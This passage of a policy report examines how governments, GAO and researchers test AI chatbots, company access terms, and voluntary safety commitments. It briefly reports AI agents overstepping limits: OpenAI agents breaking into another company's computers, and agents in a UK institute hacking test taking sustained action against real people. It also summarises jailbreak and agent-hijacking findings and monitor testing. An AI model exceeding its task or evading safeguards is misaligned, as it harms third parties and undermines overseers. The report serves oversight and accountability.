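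Staff interviews can explain what the files leave out. The employees who debated whether to report the first account could tell a reviewer whether the rule, a manager, or uncertainty about whom to call in Canada stopped them. They may also know about unwritten habits, such as a team's practice of dismissing certain flags. But people forget, and they may say less with a company lawyer in the room.

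A reviewer who gets all of this still has to trust that it is complete. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more inside information and examine the company more broadly. Only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception by the company. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

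### What the American and British agreements cover

Neither government appears to have published its agreements with AI developers. The public knows about the terms mainly from announcements and from ministers' answers in Parliament.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. Under each company's memorandum, the US centre would receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The centre also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

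When the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST added that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Experts from other government agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings.

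Britain's arrangements are similarly broad. Kanishka Narayan, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said in a written answer in April 2026 that the UK institute works with companies to assess their models' safeguards and suggest mitigations. That role is closer to reviewing a consumer chatbot than the American focus on national security is.

| Term | US centre | UK institute |
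|---|---|---|
| Scope | National security risks, joint research, and information-sharing that supports voluntary improvements | Testing models, assessing their safeguards and suggesting mitigations |
| Timing | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Confidentiality | Testing can take place in classified settings; no other rules are public | The government does not give a running commentary on which models it is testing |
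| Exit | No public terms | No public terms, but companies take part voluntarily |
| Deployed products | Covered by "post-deployment assessment" of models | Covered by testing after release |
| Records of how people use the product | No known right to see them | No known right to see them |

The last row matters most for a review like Canada's. NIST did not mention flagged conversations, account bans or police referrals when it announced the 2026 agreements. The institutes may have negotiated access to such records privately, but nothing public suggests they have.

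The British government's secrecy about its testing also protects companies that refuse to take part. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan declined in his written answer to give a running commentary on the models being tested. He said in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models since its founding, and he gave the same figure six months later. These answers do not show which companies cooperated in the meantime.

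The Commons science committee had already found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, although the companies had agreed to such testing at a summit in November 2023. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added another voluntary arrangement in the United States. It asks developers to submit certain advanced models to federal agencies 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. The order would not help with a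 chatbot that has been on the market for years, because the review comes before release.

In August, the White House finalised a framework containing the detailed rules under that order, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked several agencies for the full text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). In a court declaration the following month, Protect Democracy (2026) stated that the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the requests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether a company may limit the tests or withdraw partway through.

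### How Britain lost access for 17 days

In September 2026, the US government, which was not a party to the UK institute's agreements, put the institute's access at risk. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

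The White House made this request while weighing the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models after a series of incidents, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If a new model can find weaknesses in government computers, the government has a reason to look for them before anyone else gets the model. But the UK institute was also trying to find dangerous capabilities before release, and a delay could leave it no time to do so.

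Anthropic appeared to comply with the White House's request. It had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it made available only to a group of American organisations, though it said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Anthropic declined to comment on the request, so it is unclear how far the request caused either decision.

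Neither company could easily have ignored the White House. Protect Democracy recounts that in June the Commerce Department, citing its export-control powers, had given Anthropic 90 minutes to suspend worldwide access to two models, and did not fully lift the controls until the end of the month. A company that had just been through that might treat a polite request almost as an order. Britain had no comparable power to insist on seeing the models.

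On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters asked the White House and the companies to confirm this, but they did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute could no longer count on privileged access. They think it should build up other work, including research on verification and support for Britain's private AI-testing firms.

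The dispute did not affect outside testing of products already on sale, since the institute could still open a ChatGPT account like anyone else. It would matter more to a review that depended on special accounts or case files, because the company has to provide those and its own government could ask it to stop.

Five weeks later, on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The second is the lack of legal powers to obtain models. The MPs praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that a company will act when the institute judges a risk to be greater than the company does.

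The committee also found that Britain lacks independent verification of companies' safety claims, compulsory reporting of incidents and sufficient protection for whistleblowers, which bear more directly on chatbots already in use. A law that only gave the institute access to models would help it test what a chatbot says, but would not show it how staff handle flagged accounts. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would make staff interviews more useful, because employees could contradict their employer with less fear of losing their jobs.

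Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a compulsory testing law in early December. He warned that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas, mostly in the United States and China. The September dispute gives his argument some support, because it showed how easily another government can interrupt the supply of new models. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that already has paying customers in Britain, since the company would have to give up those customers to avoid the law. His position is also hard to reconcile with the government's October proposal for a power to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

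### Why companies limit access

A company has good reasons to refuse some requests. The clearest is the privacy of its users, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. Removing names from flagged conversations helps, but a detailed story can still identify its author. When the reviewer works for a government, users may also worry that their messages will reach the police or immigration officials, whatever the purpose of the review.

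Security is another reason to withhold a filter's settings, since anyone who knows exactly which words and patterns trigger the filter can write around them. This is a good argument against publishing the settings, but a weaker one against showing them to a few vetted reviewers. A company might also lose trade secrets if a reviewer saw its training methods and later joined a competitor.

Companies are less likely to admit that they fear what a reviewer might find. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, acknowledge that developers may worry about assessors uncovering improprieties that harm their reputation or expose them to legal risk. OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, has obvious reason to worry that a reviewer's notes could become evidence. Outsiders can't easily tell this fear from a concern for privacy, because both lead a company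 to withhold the same files.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries already show their accounts to financial auditors and potential buyers, and let security specialists try to break into their systems, under carefully controlled terms. They suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse or summarise the material for the auditors.

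A reviewer could read flagged conversations in a secure room at the company and take away only notes with no personal details. An independent assessor could also read the files and give the government conclusions instead of the messages. That would answer part of the privacy objection, but ministers would have to rely on the assessor's judgement. An AI-generated summary has a further weakness, because it could leave out the one message that should have alarmed the staff.

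### Putting assessors inside the company

Charnock and colleagues want to go further, with embedded assessments in which independent evaluators work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. The evaluators could examine live systems, read internal documents and question staff. They could also follow up unexpected findings without negotiating a new agreement. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production.

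METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is good evidence that an insider can find faults that outside tests miss, though it comes from one person's work on part of one company's systems.

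The second assessment showed that working in a company's offices does not guarantee full access. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices but, according to Charnock and colleagues, could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

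Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Both promises concern independent evaluators and do not entitle a government institute to anything. Charnock and colleagues focus on risks from AI that companies use internally, so their proposal would need adapting to review a consumer chatbot. This seems feasible. They want assessors to check whether a company's monitors flag harmful behaviour by AI agents and whether staff review and escalate the flags properly, and an assessor could ask the same questions about flagged users.

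The proposed terms would deal with many of the problems Canada ran into. The company and the assessors would agree on access before the work began. The company would grant requests for more information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to explain. It could remove sensitive details from the published report but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the assessors would tell readers whether the removals affected their conclusions.

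They would protect trade secrets by supervising the assessors, limiting what the assessors could take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. They also recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months, so that the assessors could notice if a company changed its practices after a visit.

An assessor embedded at OpenAI could have checked whether the software flagged the shooter's second account and, if so, who read the flag. They could then have watched the staff who handle such cases apply the new referral threshold. But OpenAI would have had to let the assessor in, and it could have asked them to leave unless the terms had become legally binding.

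## What faults have government tests found, and were they fixed?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given government testers more access to their systems than ordinary customers get. On 12 September 2025, each company published its own account of what the testers had found. These accounts are probably the best public evidence that voluntary reviews of AI products lead to fixes, though the companies chose what to include.

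### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and carry out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US centre received early access to the product, studied how its parts fitted together, and later attacked the released version, finding two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in. If one of those websites was an email service, the attacker might have been able to read and send email as the user.

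The testers first thought that the product's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, they found a way past those protections, and their attack succeeded about half the time. A shorter review might have reported the two flaws as harmless. The centre told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within a day of the centre's report, which is fast, but it did not say how long they had been in the released product or whether the centre tried the attack again after the fix. Part of the problem was also a conventional software flaw, which engineers can often correct in a specific piece of code. A chatbot that gives bad answers to distressed people is harder to repair, because the fault may be spread through everything the model has learned.

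### The UK institute's reports on biological weapons

In May 2025 the UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policies on biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week while OpenAI prepared the products for release that summer. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again.

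The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. One set of faults let harmful material enter or leave the product without setting off its filters, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to fix these. In response to other reports, OpenAI retrained its classifiers or changed how it enforced its rules.

It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed everything. The company wrote that it had "triaged" the reports (sorted them by urgency) and that some of them led to each kind of repair. It did not say how many remained open, how long repairs took, or how serious each weakness was. Without severity ratings, a dozen reports could describe ways to get dangerous instructions or only minor gaps.

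OpenAI had also switched off account bans for the testers, so they could keep going after attempts that would normally have got them banned. This helped them find more faults, but some of those faults would have been hard for a real attacker to reach.

By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the full set of safeguards was substantially stronger. Finding an attack that worked across many harmful requests now required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban the attacker before they succeeded. But this depends on bans keeping people out, and a ban may only delay a determined person. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

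### Anthropic's redesigned filters

Both institutes also tested Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to detect attempts to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions of these filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected and fully protected versions of its models, the filters' scores for each attempt, and documents on how the safeguards worked.

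The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic listed five kinds as examples but did not say how many faults there were in total, how serious each was or how long the repairs took. When it published the account, it had patched one kind and was still using the most recent finding to improve its safeguards.

One attack found in government testing led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class of similar attacks, because it decided that blocking only that one would leave the others open. This is good evidence that the testing mattered, since a redesign costs much more than a patch, and a company looking for easy praise would have little reason to disclose that its earlier design had a general weakness.

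Government experts can also help build a safeguard. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a filter for conversations about making such weapons. The company ran the filter on live Claude traffic and reported that early data suggested it worked well, though outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the results.

### What the institutes confirmed

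Neither institute published its own list of these faults at the time. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given its staff in-depth access, including to private tools and details of safeguards. It referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST (2025) did much the same for the US centre, crediting the centre's research with "concrete security improvements".

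The institutes therefore support the companies' accounts in outline, while the details, such as the repair within one business day, come from OpenAI. The institutes would presumably have objected to a plainly false figure. But readers wouldn't learn from either statement about a fault that a company chose to leave out, and a company has an obvious reason to describe the faults it fixed. Readers can't use a selection of successes to work out what share of all faults the companies repaired.

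Little more has been made public since the accounts of September 2025, although the US centre had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. No later account is known to describe faults and repairs in as much detail.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* again credits the two institutes with concrete improvements. It also lists what an outside test should disclose, including the system tested, the testers' methods and resources, and how they checked their results. The list does not include whether the company fixed the faults the testers found.

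The UK institute described a repair more fully when the fault was its own. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes. On 1 October the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, a reassessment of how its staff design the tests, and the work still to be done. If the institute published a similar account for each company it tested, without technical details that would help attackers, outsiders could follow a fault from discovery to repair.

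### An undercover test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, instead tested chatbots without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, had asked it to describe how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of the four most popular chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The findings became public on 18 November in GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

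GAO tested each chatbot once. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. Each of the four took less than 12 hours to provide information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan, to avoid helping anyone repeat the exercise.

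In each test the safeguards responded in some way, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, the investigators began with prepared prompts, some from academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. They then got past the safeguards with techniques that GAO describes as common. They would have abandoned a test after 24 working hours without a result, but every test took less than 12.

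GAO checked the plans with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested locations. The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan put roads in the wrong place and that high walls at another site would have made the targets difficult to see. For safety reasons, GAO did not build a device or verify every step. It judged that a person could probably carry out the plans, which leaves open whether an attack would succeed.

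It is also unclear how much the chatbots helped. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed similar testers to attempt the same task with an ordinary search engine, and its summary of the method does not describe such a comparison.

### Four failures in four, or three in 325?

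The failure rate depends on whether one counts tests or individual answers. GAO counted tests, and all four chatbots failed. According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policies.

GAO's Kevin Walsh described a similar discussion with a company he did not name. The company said that, of more than 300 prompts, a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (FedScoop, 2026) quotes Walsh's reply that the safeguards still hadn't worked, because the investigators "got the nefarious information that we were after".

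Both OpenAI and GAO can be right. A user planning an attack can ignore hundreds of refusals and keep the few answers that help. Some of those answers may break no rule on their own but still form part of a usable plan. Measured by the share of acceptable answers, ChatGPT would have scored more than 99% in a test that GAO counted as a failure.

GAO's figure also can't show which product is safest or how often a similar attempt would work, because GAO ran only one test per chatbot. Even if such attempts succeeded only half the time, all four would succeed in one exercise out of 16. But the result shows that people posing as ordinary users could defeat the safeguards on each of four leading products within a day or two of work, which is what Hassan needed to know.

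The exercise also gave the companies a chance to catch a user who appeared to be planning mass murder. Brinsa recounts that one company suspended the undercover account after the testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. By then, the investigators already had what they wanted. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors.

GAO's table of results covers refusals, deletions and suspensions but has no entry for reports to the police, though a company might have made one without GAO knowing. GAO tested ChatGPT only weeks after OpenAI told Canadian ministers about its more flexible referral threshold, so it would be useful to know whether OpenAI's staff saw the conversations at the time and what they decided. GAO could ask OpenAI, since it interviewed officials from all four companies.

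### How the companies responded to GAO

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, and said it took the finding seriously. But it said it could not verify GAO's results, and it objected to comparing the models. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

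All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, so those companies had some chance to fix specific faults. Readers of the public report don't know which company had which fault, so they can't check whether the faults were fixed.

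Anthropic's complaint has some merit. To fix a bad answer, an engineer needs to see the conversation that led to it, not a summary with the important parts removed. OpenAI evidently had enough information to find and review its own product's responses. If any company lacked that information, GAO could send it the full conversation privately without publishing anything dangerous.

### A Canadian audit found large differences

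The *Online Harms AI Audit*, a non-government study by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, addressed the harms covered by Canada's proposed online safety law. Between May and June 2026, researchers in Canada tried to obtain harmful content from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's chatbot by putting the same requests to each in long conversations. Roughly one attempt in three succeeded.

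One product refused an attack almost every time, while another gave in to the same attack about two times in three. The researchers describe this as a fortyfold gap, which implies that the stronger product failed about once in 60 attempts. The average of one in three is therefore a poor guide to the risk of using any particular chatbot. On one request, for instance, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, and Meta's product blocked the conversation before it could start. ChatGPT fell in between.

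The audit repeated attempts under similar conditions, so it could reveal differences between products that GAO's single tests could not. It also suggests that companies with weak safeguards can't simply blame the limits of the technology. If one product can refuse an attack almost every time, its competitors could probably do better too, though they might then refuse more harmless requests.

The researchers found that at least one product could supply the means to cause harm in six of the seven categories named in the law. But their one-in-three figure, like GAO's result, comes from deliberate attacks, so it doesn't measure how often safeguards fail in ordinary conversations. They also used the results to argue for legal duties on chatbot companies, so a reader might want a group with no position on the law to repeat the work.

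### What the companies' cooperation changed

The table compares the five sets of tests.

| Test | Who published the findings | Faults made public | Known repairs | Testing after repairs or updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | Two serious security flaws | Both, within one business day | None described |
| UK institute, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | OpenAI | More than a dozen reports | Several kinds, with no times given | Repeated rounds before release |
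| Both institutes, Anthropic's filters | Anthropic | Five kinds given as examples | A patch, a redesign and other improvements | Tests of successive versions |
| GAO, four chatbots | GAO | Usable attack information from all four | General improvements claimed by the companies | None known |
| Canadian researchers, four chatbots | Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy | About one attack in three succeeded | None known | Gemini compared before and after an update |

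The joint tests were better at getting specific faults fixed. Testers who could see the filters' scores knew which part had failed and could explain the problem to the engineers responsible. The US centre's experts might never have turned two apparently harmless flaws into a working attack without their early study of the product. GAO, by contrast, tested in the spring and published in November. It talked with the companies before publication, but there is no public evidence that any of them took only days to fix a fault GAO had found.

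GAO had an advantage because companies could not prepare for its test, choose the subject or keep a bad result from the public. Its investigators also used the whole product as a customer would, so they could discover that refusals, filters and account suspensions together did not stop a persistent user, even if each had passed a separate test.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. In 2025 the UK institute thought OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse had become hard to defeat. The following spring, GAO obtained plans for other kinds of attack from ChatGPT and its competitors. OpenAI had put thousands of hours into testing its biological safeguards, but their strength does not show that the company had protected ChatGPT equally well against questions about explosives or the electricity grid. Someone who read only the 2025 account could easily have assumed that it had.

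A government could combine the two methods. It could test chatbots through undercover accounts first, give each company the conversations with its chatbot as soon as the tests ended, and then send in specialists to find out why the safeguards had failed. A company could still turn the specialists away, but it would know that the government already had evidence of a fault and could publish it.

### Did anyone test the repairs?

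The UK institute's repeated rounds of testing with OpenAI are the strongest evidence of retesting. The institute could see whether a change had made attacks harder, and OpenAI had a reason to do more than block the exact example it had received. Anthropic gave both institutes successive versions of its filters, which had the same advantage. Both companies were still developing these safeguards, however, and neither described a government test of the same repairs months later.

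A later test is necessary because an improvement can disappear or make a model less safe in other ways. The Canadian researchers were testing Gemini when Google updated it. Its overall failure rate stayed roughly the same, but it became safer on some harms and less safe on others. Someone who retested only one of the improved categories would have concluded that the update worked. Google correctly told GAO that its models had changed since the spring, but that alone does not show that the current ones are safer.

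No repeat of GAO's test appears to be public. A fair repeat would use the original prompts to check whether the known faults were fixed, and new prompts to check that the companies had not simply blocked the old ones. It would also include harmless questions on the same subjects, because a chatbot that refuses to explain how the electricity grid works might pass a security test but would be less useful to students and engineers.

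Hassan is due to take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, and has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks. She could ask the companies which of the faults GAO found they have fixed, and ask GAO to repeat the tests. That would give the companies a deadline, which their general promises to improve lacked.

### Self-harm, dependence and children

The published joint tests covered biological weapons, the hijacking of an AI agent, and attempts to bypass filters against malicious use. GAO added bombs and the electricity grid. These are reasonable subjects for national security experts, and a single successful attack could kill many people. But none of these tests measured how a chatbot treats a suicidal user, or whether someone gradually comes to depend on it.

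Independent groups have done more to test risks to young people. The Canadian researchers found that none of the four chatbots they tested checked a user's age. A chatbot can't reliably apply rules for teenagers if it can't identify which users are teenagers, and a tester who tried only to obtain weapons information would miss this problem.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with simulated teenage users who appeared to be planning violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight chatbots assisted them. Meta objected that simulated tests did not reflect how people use its product, and OpenAI described the method as adversarial. SOFX reported that Google said it had since given Gemini stricter filters for content involving minors and violence, and that Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had restricted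 access for people under 18. A government could check both changes with new teenage accounts, although this would still test only for violence and not for self-harm.

Testers can't judge a conversation about self-harm only by counting refusals. If a user writes that they want to die, a chatbot that refuses to discuss it may leave them feeling more alone. A good response might keep the person talking, avoid giving information about methods, and direct them to a helpline that operates where they live. Testers can easily check the helpline from an ordinary account, but to judge the rest, clinicians would need to agree on what counts as a failure and then read whole conversations.

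Dependence is even harder to test for, because there may be no single bad answer. Each reply could be kind and sensible while the user sleeps less, sees fewer friends and spends more of every evening with the chatbot. A tester who pretends to be lonely for a week can record whether the chatbot encourages them to stay, but can't show whether it would have changed a real person's life. Researchers would have to follow willing users for months, ask about their lives offline, and compare them with similar people who used the chatbot less or not at all.

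## Do AI companies keep the promises they make to governments?

All four companies in GAO's test said afterwards that they had improved their safeguards. AI companies have also made more formal promises, which researchers have tried to check. In July 2023 the Biden White House negotiated eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust with seven companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

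In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The scores don't show that the companies kept about half of their promises.

### How the researchers scored 16 companies

The White House set out the commitments in a three-page document that did not explain what a company had to do to keep them. Wang and colleagues therefore used the document's wording to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses and whether it protects children.

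The researchers gave a company a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question described. They used documents gathered by 31 December 2024 and, for questions about a particular model, looked at the company's leading one. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence that counted towards its score.

Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, 480 answers each, and gave a source for each answer. They agreed on 363 (about 76%). The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people who guessed at random, saying "yes" half the time, would agree on about 240. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team settled the disputed answers by discussion and published its reasons, so readers can check the scores.

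OpenAI got 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple got four points, which may partly reflect its late start. It had signed less than six months before the cut-off, while every other company had had at least 15 months. Small differences in the ranking mean little. Google ranks above Microsoft if every question counts equally, but slightly below it if every commitment counts equally.

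The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because the researchers gave members credit for sharing information through the forum. But that affected only two of the 30 questions, so it can explain at most about 7 percentage points of the gap.

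### The strongest and weakest topics

The companies did best on watermarking and provenance, which means marking audio and images so that people can tell an AI system made them. The average score was 92%, but half of the companies got full marks automatically because they did not make audio or images. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment. Six of those eight help run an industry body that sets a common standard for labelling content. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero.

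Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% and 23%, and either is the lowest of the eight commitments. The difference seems to come from Palantir. The text lists it among 11 companies with no points, but the table of scores gives it all three.

Companies also scored badly on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, averaging 34%, and half of them scored zero. The low scores surprised the researchers, because companies that offer rewards have good reason to advertise them. The average for red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its faults, was only 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming for all the risks named in the commitment.

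### Scoring one promise for one company

The seventh commitment is the most relevant to consumer chatbots. It covers the staff who deal with abuse and dangerous users, known as trust and safety teams, as well as safety research, privacy and children. Wang and colleagues turned it into four questions. This is how Anthropic scored:

| Promise | Points | The researchers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | 0 | Anthropic described safety as a company-wide goal, but they found no evidence that it had empowered this team |
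| Advance AI safety research | 1 | Anthropic had published its research plans, including work on understanding how models reach their answers |
| Advance privacy | 0 | They found no relevant evidence |
| Protect children | 1 | Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children |

One of the four points went to companies that identified a trust and safety team and showed that it had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Anthropic scored 50% on this commitment, slightly below the average of 55%. Google got all four points.

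OpenAI got three points, missing the one for its trust and safety team. About six months after the cut-off, OpenAI's staff made their decision about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. The missing point was a weak warning of that decision, because 14 of the 16 companies missed the same point. OpenAI would also probably have got the point if it had published a page describing a well-funded team with broad powers, even with the same referral threshold.

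### What low and high scores mean

A zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence, so a company could have kept a commitment and still scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Adobe attacked its own image generator, Firefly, to look for weaknesses, but it got no point because the researchers could not tell which risks it had covered. Companies may also have good reason to withhold information, since publishing every detail of how they protect their model weights would help people who want to steal them.

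Security only partly explains why companies disclosed so little. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had satisfied each of the three questions on model weights, so its competitors could probably have disclosed more without much danger. Companies also don't need to hide whether they have a trust and safety team for security reasons.

A high score shows that a company has described a safeguard, but not that the safeguard works. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers' rule was to credit helpful steps and ignore contradictory ones. OpenAI and Google came first and third in the study, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), families have sued both companies, alleging that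 their chatbots encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide. None of the study's 30 questions would have shown how well ChatGPT or Gemini responds to a suicidal user.

The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fit the commitments. Every company got the point for reporting what its model can do, which it would want to tell customers anyway. To find out what the commitments achieved, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

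Companies have published accounts of how they kept their promises, and some of these accounts are generous. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by releasing material about its models to the public. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the rewards covered its AI systems. Anthropic published a more helpful account, a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page gives critics specific claims to check, although it does not prove that Anthropic did everything listed.

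### Who checked the later promises?

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made another set of promises at a summit in Seoul. They committed to managing risks, being accountable and informing outsiders. The core of these commitments is the safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it will handle severe risks from its most capable models. Wang and colleagues describe these promises but do not score them.

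The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 items in its Summer 2026 index. One item covered the Seoul commitments, but it is only one of ten behind each company's information-sharing grade, so readers can't tell from the grade whether a company kept its Seoul promises. The institute's comments on individual companies are more informative. Z.ai signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, but two years later the institute found that it had no published safety framework. The institute also told Mistral, a French company that had signed, to publish a full framework.

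Z.ai's missing framework is closer to a visibly broken promise than almost anything in the White House study, because publishing the document is a large part of the commitment's purpose. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did publish frameworks but have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A company that weakens its framework can still say it follows it, so scorers have to compare the old and new versions.

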